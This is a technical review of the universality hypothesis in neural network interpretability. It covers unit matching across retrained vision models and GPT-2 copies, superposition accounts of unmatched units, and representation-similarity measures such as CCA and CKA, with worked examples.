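# Do different neural networks learn the same features, representations and algorithms?

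## What it means for two models to learn the same thing

The universality hypothesis is that separately trained artificial neural networks learn the same features and circuits, which means, roughly, the same internal detectors and the same ways of combining them. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the function's outputs fit a body of data. Two runs that start from different random weights end with different weights, but often perform about equally well. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained the same image classifier four times from different random weights. Each network's first guess was right for between 58.65% and 58.84% of the test pictures. The hypothesis concerns whether such networks reach their answers in the same way, which their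 similar scores leave open.

### The parts of a network

Most of the vocabulary can be explained using the small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). The model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers into another. A unit is one position in the output list, and the values of all the units for a given input form the layer's activation vector. The layer examined in the paper has 512 units, so each token produces an activation vector of 512 numbers. The activation vectors for a set of inputs make up the layer's representation of that set.

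The model is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and later layers take their input from it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

Many units respond to more than one thing, and researchers call such units polysemantic. One unit in the model of Bricken and colleagues responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, and no unit specialises in it. The unit that correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The layer still encodes Arabic script as a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of units. In this case, 27 units have a weight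 of at least 0.1 in magnitude. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in Arabic script", that a model encodes, usually as a direction.

To find the direction, Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

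Here **x** is the activation vector, **b** a constant vector, **d**ᵢ the direction of entry *i*, and *f*ᵢ(**x**) how strongly that entry is active, which is zero for most entries on any one token. An entry, together with its direction and activation, is called a latent. The main dictionary had 4,096 latents for 512 units. One of these latents is active mostly on Arabic script, which makes up 81% of the tokens where it is active and 98% of those where its activation exceeds 5. A latent is an estimate of a feature and may be a poor one. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models really consist of features or features are only a convenient description.

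Researchers can use simpler tools when they can already name the concept they are looking for. A probe is a direction or small classifier, fitted to labelled examples, that detects a concept in a model's activations. For example, a probe for Arabic script would separate Arabic passages from other text. Researchers can also add a steering vector to the activations to change what the model does. Bricken and colleagues intervened similarly with their latent. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value, the model produced Arabic text.

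A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In a model this small, a circuit can be very short. For example, the Arabic latent acts on the output to make Arabic characters more probable. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a longer circuit in the image network InceptionV1, where a car detector combines window detectors in the upper part of its receptive field with wheel detectors in the lower part.

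A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run. Bricken and colleagues retrained their model with the same data and settings but a different seed, and trained a separate SAE on this second copy. They searched the second SAE for the latent whose activity over about 41 million tokens best matched that of the Arabic latent. The two had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be perfect, and the matching latent also responded to Arabic script. This is evidence for the universality of one feature across two seeds. Bricken and colleagues chose the feature because it was easy to analyse, so the result can't be generalised to the other 4,095 latents.

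### The hypothesis and the question before it

Li and colleagues studied what they called convergent learning. They counted two networks as converging if individual units in each responded alike, or if groups of units spanned similar low-dimensional spaces even though no single unit had a counterpart in the other network.

Five years later Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of a network and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits. The third, which they called universality, is that "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called all three speculative and modelled them on the claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. Their evidence for universality, which they described as anecdotal, was that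 detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse patterns, recur in several vision networks. This led them to suspect that universality is true, but it did not settle whether such low-level features are the exception or the rule.

The wording covers two claims, one about features and one about circuits, and the first could be true without the second. It also does not specify how similar two features or circuits must be to count as analogous, and much of the later disagreement is about this.

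### Why raw comparison fails

Comparing two networks unit by unit, the first with the first and the second with the second, does not show whether they have learned the same thing. In a made-up example, the original network has a layer of two units, one that responds to Arabic and one that responds to Hebrew. Its output is ten times the first activation plus five times the second. Two other networks compute the same output, although their units don't match the original's by position.

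| Network | Activations on an Arabic text | Activations on a Hebrew text | Output weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (5, 0) | (0, 5) | (10, 5) | 50 and 25 |
| Units swapped | (0, 5) | (5, 0) | (5, 10) | 50 and 25 |
| Space rotated | (4, −3) | (3, 4) | (11, −2) | 50 and 25 |

Swapping two units in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. But comparing the original and reordered networks by position would pair each swapped unit with a different one, and so miss that the networks are equivalent. A layer of 512 units has so many possible orders that the number has more than a thousand digits. Li and colleagues noted that their image classifiers had many equivalent versions for this reason, so they searched for the reordering that brought one network closest to another before judging how alike the two were.

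The rotated network is harder to recognise. Each of its activations mixes the two old ones (0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second, and 0.8 times the second minus 0.6 times the first), and the output weights undergo the same rotation, so the network's output does not change. Both units now respond to both languages, and reordering them will not recover an Arabic unit. The network still has an Arabic direction, but that direction no longer lines up with a single unit.

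Rotation is harmless only in some parts of a network. Many layers apply a function to each unit separately, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. That function would turn the activations (4, −3) into (4, 0) and reduce the output on the Arabic text from 50 to 44, whereas the swapped network would still give 50. The residual stream has no such unit-by-unit step apart from a normalisation that depends slightly on the coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested rotating the stream in a transformer with 200 million parameters, after altering its normalisation to remove that dependence. They multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that takes input from the stream or adds output to it. The model's prediction error hardly changed, and using a different seed made a much larger difference.

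In the same experiments, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual stream coordinates in a typical layer of the unaltered model took extreme values. None would be expected to stand out if the coordinates were arbitrary in practice as well as in principle. Elhage and colleagues suspect the cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately for each weight, but they do not consider this settled. A match between single coordinates of two residual streams could therefore be a by-product of the training algorithm.

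### Outputs, geometry, features and algorithm

Once reorderings and rotations are out of the way, there are still four different things that two models can share.

Two models can share outputs, meaning they give the same answer to the same input. This is stricter than equal accuracy, since two classifiers that are both right 58.7% of the time may fail on different pictures. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews an example of shared outputs, in which image generators with different architectures turn the same random noise into near-identical images.

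Two networks can share the geometry of a representation, meaning that the same inputs lie close together in a layer and the same inputs lie far apart. All three networks in the table have the same geometry, because neither swapping nor rotating changes any distance. But networks with equal outputs can have different geometries. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examines networks trained to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. The networks place each number on a circle. One design adds the two vectors before any further processing, and within each group of units that the researchers analysed, the activations fill a flat disc. Another design puts the two vectors side by side, and the activations form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Both designs give 13 for the pairs (3, 10)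 and (10, 3), but the two pairs fall on the same point of the disc and on separate points of the torus.

Li and colleagues found groups of units in different networks that spanned the same low-dimensional spaces, although the individual units differed. They suggest that one network might use six units to cover a space of human faces and another five, so a one-to-one matching would leave the sixth unit with an almost unrelated partner. The underlying directions may still agree even when the units don't. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) tested how well SAE latents match when the geometry is identical, by training two sets of SAEs with different seeds on the same language model. The average correlation between a latent and its best match in the other set was 0.81. Some of the mismatch that SAEs show between two models must therefore come from the SAEs.

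Matching can also pair features that are different. Olah and colleagues point out that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would be highly correlated, since pictures of dogs contain fur.

Finally, two models can share an algorithm, the sequence of steps that leads from features to output. Wang and colleagues compared a transformer with Mamba, an architecture that carries a running state from token to token, and found many similar features in the two. Both also contain an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. In Mamba, though, information about a token often enters the running state one position late, a delay the transformer doesn't have. Wang and colleagues regard the circuits as analogous despite this difference, but they would count as different under a definition that required the same steps in the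 same order.

Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, tries to make such judgements less arbitrary. He starts from the attention head, the transformer component that moves information from one token's position to another's. Suppose a researcher finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a model keep track of noun phrases. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so that finding gives no reason to expect the same two heads to do the job in a retrained copy. Trott proposes five respects in which circuits might still correspond:

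- function: removing either circuit changes behaviour in a similar way
- development: the circuits appear at similar points in training
- position: they occupy similar layers, in absolute or relative terms
- relations: their internal structure and their links to other components are alike
- configuration: they have similar positions in the space of weights.

He considers function the most important, and two circuits may of course agree in some of these respects and not in others.

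A reported difference between algorithms can also be mistaken. Zhong and colleagues claimed in 2023 that transformers trained on modular addition use one of two circuits, depending on how their attention works. Both circuits start by representing the numbers as points on a circle, but one was supposed to add the two numbers' angles and the other their vectors. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded trained models of both kinds and found the same disc-shaped representation in each, and they argue that the algorithm is the same too.

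### What depends on the answer

Olah and colleagues compare the question to one in biology. If every species had cells with entirely different organelles and proteins, studying cells in general would make little sense, and biologists would study only the few species that mattered to them. Similarly, if universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features and look for those features in each new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of models of particular importance to society, study each from scratch, and hope that these models stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues do not think a negative answer would be fatal to research on circuits, and they allow for intermediate cases in which some lessons carry over and others do not.

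Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are more pessimistic about what a negative answer would mean. If small networks can learn unrelated circuits for one simple task, then a large language model might hold many unrelated circuits for the same task at once, and fully studying even a single model could become unmanageable.

On balance, the evidence up to 2026 suggests that different networks learn similar representations. Simon and colleagues list studies that found this similarity across random starting weights, network widths, architectures and training objectives. They add that its extent is not fully known, and that the amount researchers find depends heavily on which measure they use.

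## Individual units that recur in vision networks and in retrained copies of GPT-2

Some researchers test whether features are universal by comparing single units across networks. Two networks match only if both learn the same feature and each represents it with one unit. This test is strict because a network can encode a feature as a direction that doesn't align with any unit.

### Edge and curve detectors

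Edge detectors are the oldest example of a feature that recurs in separate visual systems. In the primary visual cortex of mammals, neurons called simple cells respond to patterns with a particular position, orientation and scale, such as a diagonal edge in one small part of the visual field. A filter that responds this way is called a Gabor filter. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field trained an algorithm on unlabelled natural images to describe each image with only a few active elements, the principle that SAEs later applied to activations. The elements it learned resembled simple cells.

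The result depended on the objective as well as the images. Olshausen and Field (1996) discuss principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. On 8×8-pixel patches of natural scenes, it did not give a full set of cell-like filters. Their longer paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), attributes the cell-like filters to the combination of natural images and sparse activity.

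Image classifiers learn a different task, naming what is in a picture, but their first layers also tend to contain Gabor filters, along with detectors for blobs of colour. Li and colleagues found groups of matching filters for diagonal edges and for colours in two separately trained classifiers. The strength of the filters' responses was less consistent. The edge filter with the highest average activation was horizontal in two of their four networks and vertical in the other two. In one network, the two most active filters responded to plain black or light blue areas, but in two of the others, none of the eight most active filters did.

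The recurring units in later layers include two kinds that Olah and colleagues described, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. The latter respond to boundaries between fine and coarse patterns. These examples are weak evidence for universality in general, because they don't show what proportion of units recur. To estimate that proportion, researchers have to look for a counterpart to every unit, including units whose function nobody can name.

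### Matching every unit in vision networks

Li and colleagues had already attempted this in 2015. Their four networks were versions of AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, and each filter counts as one unit. Li and colleagues compared two of the networks as follows:

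1. They ran a large set of test pictures through both networks and recorded the activation of every unit, at every position in the picture.
2. For each pair of units in the same layer, one from each network, they calculated the correlation between the two sets of activations. Correlation ignores scale, so a unit that is always twice as active as another still matches it perfectly.
3. They assigned each unit in one network to its most highly correlated unit in the other. Under this best-match assignment, several units can share a partner.
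4. They then searched for the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation, in which no two units share a partner.

For most first-layer units, the two assignments gave the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match, as expected if one network has more units than the other for the same group of features.

Some units had nearly perfect counterparts, while the worst-matched units correlated at only about 0.3 with their closest counterparts. Correlation can miss some kinds of dependence, so Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's activation reduces uncertainty about another's. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

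They also tested whether a unit without a good partner could be predicted from several units at once. For each layer, they fitted a linear map that predicts every unit in one network as a weighted sum of units in the other. A penalty on the weights pushed most of them to zero, so each prediction relied on only a few units. The table compares maps fitted with no penalty and with a moderate one.

| Convolutional layer | Units | Units with no match above 0.5 | Prediction error, no penalty | Prediction error, moderate penalty |
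|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.477 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 |

In the first two layers, the penalty hardly increased the error. After some tuning of the penalty, each prediction used an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. So many units in these layers that have no single counterpart in the other network are close to a combination of a few of its units.

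In the later layers, the maps predicted poorly even without a penalty. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the representations really differed or the fitting had failed. The fifth-layer results suggest that fitting was at least part of the problem, because the map without a penalty had a higher error than a map with one, even though it could have used the same weights.

The last method allowed many-to-many matches. Li and colleagues pooled the units of both networks and grouped them into clusters of highly correlated units. One cluster in the second layer contained four units from one network and three from the other, all of which responded to green objects. Other clusters contained units from only one network. Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only some of the time.

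These networks differed only in their starting weights. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) looked for shared units in eight vision models with different designs and training objectives. One was a classifier trained on labels, one (CLIP) learned from pictures paired with text, three learned from pictures alone, and three were generators, which turn random noise into pictures.

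A generator does not take pictures as input, so the researchers recorded its activations while it produced 1,600 of them, then gave the same pictures to the other models. They compared units from all layers and kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. A generator unit counted as shared if it had such a partner in every other model. After merging duplicates, they typically found around 50 shared concepts for a given set of models and pictures. For pictures of tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, these included the fish, the person's head, hand and shirt, and contours, shading and skin tone.

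The researchers also used the matched units to edit pictures. They lowered the activation pattern of a chosen generator unit and searched for a new noise input that would produce the lowered pattern. The resulting pictures no longer showed the beer in a glass or the food on a plate. This links the unit to the concept in the generator, but it does not test what the matching unit does in the other models.

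The method can also pair units for the wrong reason. In one picture of a dog with no visible tongue, the matched units in two models were active where the tongue would normally be. The units may have been responding to the surroundings in which tongues usually appear. The rule for keeping a pair also sets no minimum correlation, and 50 concepts is few for networks with thousands of units. *Rosetta Neurons* is good evidence that some units recur in networks trained on very different objectives, but not that a typical unit does.

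### Five retrained copies of GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied unit matching to replicas of GPT-2, a series of transformer language models that OpenAI released in 2019. They used five copies each of the small and medium versions, trained from different seeds. They kept the design and training data the same to make universality as likely as possible, so that the result would be a rough upper bound for models that differ more.

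They examined the units in the feed-forward layers, which process each token's activations separately. For each unit *i* in one copy, they calculated an excess correlation:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

Here *m* stands for each of the other four copies, and ρ is the correlation between unit *i* and unit *j* of copy *m* over 100 million tokens. The first term is unit *i*'s highest correlation with any unit in that copy. The second term is a baseline, calculated the same way after a random matrix approximately rotates the activations in each layer. It is the highest correlation we would expect if individual units were no more meaningful than arbitrary directions. A unit with a high excess correlation therefore matches another unit much better than it matches a random mixture of units.

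Gurnee and colleagues called a unit universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 units (about 1.3%) met this threshold. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family. The choice of copy made little difference. An average unit's best-match correlation was only 0.049 higher in the most favourable copy than in the least favourable one.

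The universal units were unusual in other ways. They tended to have large weights and to be inactive on most tokens but strongly active on a few, which is what one would expect of a unit that detects a single feature. Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of them into families:

- units for a particular word or part of a word, mostly in the first two layers
- units for a letter of the alphabet, which also respond to tokens that begin with it (18 of the 26 letters had one)
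- units that respond to the previous token, for example when it contains a comma
- units that track a token's position in the text
- units for grammatical properties, such as negation, plurals and verb forms
- units for a topic or context, such as medical text or places in Japan.

Some of the universal units are near duplicates. For example, Gurnee and colleagues observed 105 units that respond to the marker at the start of a text. The universal units must therefore represent fewer distinct features than there are units.

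Most universal units in later layers act directly on the prediction. One raises the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years, and another lowers the probability of tokens with an opening parenthesis. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, units that promote a set of tokens became more common after about the middle layer, but units that suppress a set of tokens outnumbered them in the final layers. The copies' computation is therefore organised similarly, which could be true even if no individual unit had a match in another copy.

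Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on individual units. One unit in the last layer had large weights but almost no direct effect on any token's probability. When they fixed it at higher values, the ranking of the correct next token hardly changed, but the model's probabilities became more evenly spread. The unit seems to regulate confidence through the step that rescales the residual stream before the output. Another unit can switch off an attention head by directing the head's attention to the start of the text, where there is little information to copy. These units form simple circuits with the components they act on. But Gurnee and colleagues ran the interventions on one copy of a model at a time, so the experiments are stronger evidence of what the units do than of whether these circuits are universal.

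*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) examined five copies of GPT-2 small at three points in training. It used the same threshold but applied it to each pair of copies separately, over 5 million tokens. The share of universal units was 4.74% after 100,000 training steps, 5.56% after 200,000 and 5.71% after 300,000. More than 80% of the units that were universal at one point remained so at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% did. Most of the eventual matches already existed at the first measurement, a quarter of the way through training, so the study doesn't show when in that first quarter they appeared or in what order.

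Nandan and colleagues also set the output of all universal units to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially and increased its error, with by far the largest effect in the first layer. Removing non-universal units had little effect. This comparison is hard to interpret. They describe the second set as all non-universal units, which would be about 94% of the total, and it would be surprising if a model could predict almost as well without nearly all its feed-forward units. Universal units also tend to have larger weights, so removing them would probably increase error more whether or not they recur. A fairer control would remove equal numbers of units with similar weights from the same layers.

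### Why most units have no counterpart

The low share is partly due to the threshold. At an excess correlation of 0.4 instead of 0.5, Nandan and colleagues counted 11.33% of units as universal at the last checkpoint, about twice as many. An excess correlation of 0.5 is also a stricter requirement than the plain correlation of 0.5 that Li and colleagues used, so the figures for language and vision are not directly comparable. Even by the more lenient standard, only 8% of the units in the fourth layer of AlexNet had a match, so poor matching is not limited to language models.

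But a more lenient threshold would still leave most units in GPT-2 without a counterpart. Either the other copies lack the features that these units represent, or they spread those features over several units. Correlations between single units cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Bricken and colleagues found an Arabic-script feature in two copies of their model. The feature was spread across several units, so a search for matching units would have missed it. The maps between the early layers of AlexNet are similar evidence from vision, since a few units together often predicted a unit that had no single counterpart.

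The activations of the unmatched units in GPT-2 also fit this explanation. Gurnee and colleagues found that these activations usually follow a bell curve, which typically results from adding many unrelated contributions. If the unmatched units each detected a single feature that the other copies lacked, they should instead be inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as the universal units are.

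Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, develop this idea into a quantitative account. It relies on superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by mixing several features in each unit. They assume that features differ in importance, so that the feature of rank *r* has an importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with β greater than 1. Each feature also has an isolation score $s_r$. The score is high if some unit's activity comes mostly from that feature, and zero if the feature is thoroughly mixed with others. A network with *N* units then divides a limited budget of isolation among its features:

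$$\max_{s_r \ge 0}\ \sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

The constant κ sets the budget per unit. Because of the logarithm, separating a badly mixed feature helps more than further separating one that is already well isolated. In the best solution, features above a certain rank are isolated to some degree, with the most important isolated the most, and the rest stay mixed. A feature has a matching unit in another network only if its isolation exceeds a threshold, because otherwise it is hidden by the mixture, which differs between networks. As the network grows, part of the additional budget goes to features that are already isolated, so the number of matching units grows only as $N^{1/\beta}$, more slowly than the number of units.

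The researchers paired language models of similar size from different families, including GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and Qwen-2.5, and counted two units as a match when each was the other's closest partner. In models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of matches grew as the number of units raised to a power between roughly 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units would have about four times as many matches, so the share of units with a match would fall by about 60%. The exponents for vision models fell in a similar range. Untrained networks produced few matches and no consistent growth, so the matching procedure alone is unlikely to explain the trend.

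Gurnee and colleagues suggested, as one possible reason why GPT-2 medium had a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 small, that the share declines with model size. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is close to GPT-2 small in size but had a share similar to GPT-2 medium's.

The account also predicts that matched units should become more selective in larger models while the rest remain mixed. To test this in language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how far each unit's output favours a small set of tokens. In Pythia, this concentration increased with model size for matched units and stayed near zero for the others. For the vision model OpenCLIP, they had GPT-5.4 judge whether the 20 pictures that most activated a unit shared a single visual feature. The proportion of units that passed rose with model size among matched units and fell among unmatched ones.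 Both measures are indirect, and the researchers recommend using them only to compare groups of units.

Matched units in larger Pythia models also responded more often to code and mathematics, although models of all sizes had the same training data. In a comparison of just two units, the matched one picked out JavaScript functions from a collection in several programming languages with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no errors. The unmatched one, which also responded to JavaScript, scored 0.09, little better than the 0.06 of random selection.

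Superposition is the better-supported explanation for most of the missing matches, but these results do not rule out the possibility that the networks learned different features. Dravid and colleagues assume that networks trained on the same data share the same features, with the same order of importance. Their account explains how a shared feature can fail to produce a matching unit, but because it assumes that features are shared, it cannot be used to test whether the features mixed into unmatched units are. Li and colleagues' clusters with units from only one network may reflect features that are not shared. Testing this requires separating the mixed features in each network, for example with SAEs, and comparing the resulting directions instead of the units.

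## Scores for comparing layers, tested on copies of one small network

Matching units one at a time misses any feature that a network spreads over several units. Many researchers therefore compare whole layers, using a formula that turns two representations into a single number. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, count more than 100 methods for comparing representations. The choice of method matters for universality because widely used measures give conflicting results on whether networks that differ only in their starting weights learn similar representations (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021, *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*).

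To compute any of these measures, a researcher runs *n* inputs through both networks and records the activations of one layer in each. This gives two matrices, **X** and **Y**, with one row per input and one column per unit. The layers can have different widths, so **X** has *p*₁ columns and **Y** has *p*₂. The researcher usually subtracts each column's mean so that a unit's average activation doesn't affect the score.

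### Which differences should count

Most of the measures below ignore the order of the units, rotations of the activation space and the overall scale of the activations. The main dispute is whether a measure should ignore all invertible linear maps, which also include stretching the space more in some directions than in others.

One argument for ignoring these maps is that the next layer can undo them. That layer multiplies the activations **X** by a weight matrix **W**. If a map **A** turns **X** into **XA**, replacing **W** with **A**⁻¹**W** cancels the map, and the network's output stays the same.

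Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that a score should nevertheless change when the space is stretched. They prove that a score unaffected by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between networks when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs being compared. With 100 units and 100 inputs, a linear map can turn almost any arrangement of the activation vectors into almost any other, so every network gets the same score. Some convolutional layers have more units than the training set has images.

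They also object that the amount of variation in each direction carries information. Networks with different starting weights develop similar large principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. A score that ignores stretching can't distinguish two networks that share only their largest components from two that share only their smallest.

### How the measures work

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the units in **X** and a weighted sum of the units in **Y** that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then repeats the search, each time requiring the new sums to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones:

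$$\rho_i = \max_{\mathbf{w}_i,\mathbf{v}_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(\mathbf{X}\mathbf{w}_i,\ \mathbf{Y}\mathbf{v}_i)$$

If *p*₁ is the smaller width, this produces *p*₁ correlations, and the score is their mean or the mean of their squares. Applying an invertible linear map to a layer doesn't change the score, because the weights can compensate for it.

Two variants give less influence to directions with little variation, which may be mostly noise. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the smallest principal components, typically keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but takes a weighted mean:

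$$\mathrm{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \left|\langle \mathbf{X}\mathbf{w}_i,\ \mathbf{x}_j\rangle\right|$$

Here **x**ⱼ is the column of activations for unit *j*. Because the weights depend on individual units, rotating **X** can change the PWCCA score.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks, has a simple linear form:

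$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{Y}^\top\mathbf{X}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X}\rVert_F\ \lVert \mathbf{Y}^\top\mathbf{Y}\rVert_F}$$

The symbol ‖·‖ with subscript *F* stands for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other. The score runs from 0 to 1, and neither rotation nor overall scaling affects it. Written in terms of principal components, it becomes

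$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i^X\lambda_j^Y\langle \mathbf{u}_i^X,\mathbf{u}_j^Y\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_i^X)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_j^Y)^2}}$$

where λ is the variation along a component and **u** is the component's pattern across the inputs. If every λ were equal, this would be the mean squared CCA correlation, apart from a factor that depends on the widths. The λs make large components count for much more. A component with ten times the variation in both networks has a hundred times the weight.

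Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each network, it calculates the dissimilarity between every pair of inputs, such as the distance between their activation vectors. The score is the rank correlation between the two networks' lists of dissimilarities, which is 1 if the pairs are in the same order in both lists.

Procrustes distance measures how far apart the two representations remain after the best possible rotation or reflection **Q**:

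$$d^2 = \min_{\mathbf{Q}^\top\mathbf{Q}=\mathbf{I}}\lVert \mathbf{Y}-\mathbf{X}\mathbf{Q}\rVert_F^2 = \lVert\mathbf{X}\rVert_F^2+\lVert\mathbf{Y}\rVert_F^2-2\lVert\mathbf{Y}^\top\mathbf{X}\rVert_*$$

The last term is the sum of the matrix's singular values, the amounts by which it stretches space along its main directions. Researchers usually rescale both representations to the same overall size first, so that the squared distance lies between 0 and 2, where 0 is a perfect match.

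Mutual kNN disregards the distances themselves and compares only which inputs are neighbours. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, define it as

$$\text{mutual kNN} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i}\lvert A_i\cap B_i\rvert$$

where *A*ᵢ is the set of the *k* inputs closest to input *i* in **X**, and *B*ᵢ is the corresponding set in **Y**. Any change that preserves these sets leaves the score as it was, even if the distances change a great deal.

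### A worked example

Suppose a layer with two units processes four inputs. One copy of the layer rotates the activations by 45 degrees, and another multiplies the second unit's activations by three.

| Input | Original | Rotated copy | Stretched copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | (1, 3) |
| B | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | (1, −3) |
| C | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (−1, 3) |
| D | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) | (−1, −3) |

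Every unit in the rotated copy has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with every unit in the original, so no unit has a clear counterpart. CKA is still 1, because its numerator and denominator are both 32. The numerator is the sum of the squares of the four dot products between original and rotated units, each of which is 2.83 or −2.83. The denominator is the product of two terms, each equal to the square root of 32.

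With two uncorrelated units, the best match between an old and a new unit can't have a correlation below 0.71, but it can be lower in wider layers. If a rotation evenly mixed 512 uncorrelated units with equal variance, every correlation between an old and a new unit would be about 0.04 in size, and CKA would still be 1.

| Measure, compared with the original | Rotated copy | Stretched copy |
|---|---|---|
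| Best correlation between single units | 0.71 | 1 |
| CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.78 |
| RSA, using distances | 1 | 0.87 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | 0 | 0.21 |
| Mutual kNN, *k* = 2 | 1 | 1 |

Unit matching gives the stretched copy a perfect score and the rotated copy an imperfect one, while CKA does the reverse. Mutual kNN is 1 for both copies because each input keeps the same two nearest neighbours. This is weak evidence of similarity, because with so few inputs, neighbours picked at random would score 0.67 on average.

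### Finding the corresponding layer in ten copies

Kornblith and colleagues tested several similarity measures on a small convolutional network with ten layers, which sorts pictures into ten classes with about 89% accuracy. They trained ten copies from different starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another copy, and counted the match as correct if both layers were in the same position. They left out the output layer, so a random guess among the remaining nine would be correct about 11% of the time.

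| Measure | Corresponding layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Linear regression here means predicting each unit in one layer from all the units in the other and measuring the share of variance explained. CKA depends heavily on the rescaling done by its denominator, without which it would have succeeded only 22.2% of the time. The test did not include RSA, Procrustes distance or mutual kNN.

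This result suggests that the intermediate layers of separately trained networks have more in common than earlier studies had indicated. No measure could pair the layers correctly 99.3% of the time if they were unrelated, so CCA's failure to match them is evidence of a weakness in CCA.

When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, however, all the measures, including CCA, did much better than chance. Linear CKA succeeded 73.6% to 95.6% of the time and mean squared CCA 87.8% to 95.3%, depending on where in each layer they recorded the activations.

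A successful pairing also requires only that the corresponding layer be more similar than the others, so it can happen when two layers share a small part of their representations. Kornblith and colleagues estimated that two copies of the small image network shared only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes, in the 64-unit layer just before the output.

### Scores and behaviour

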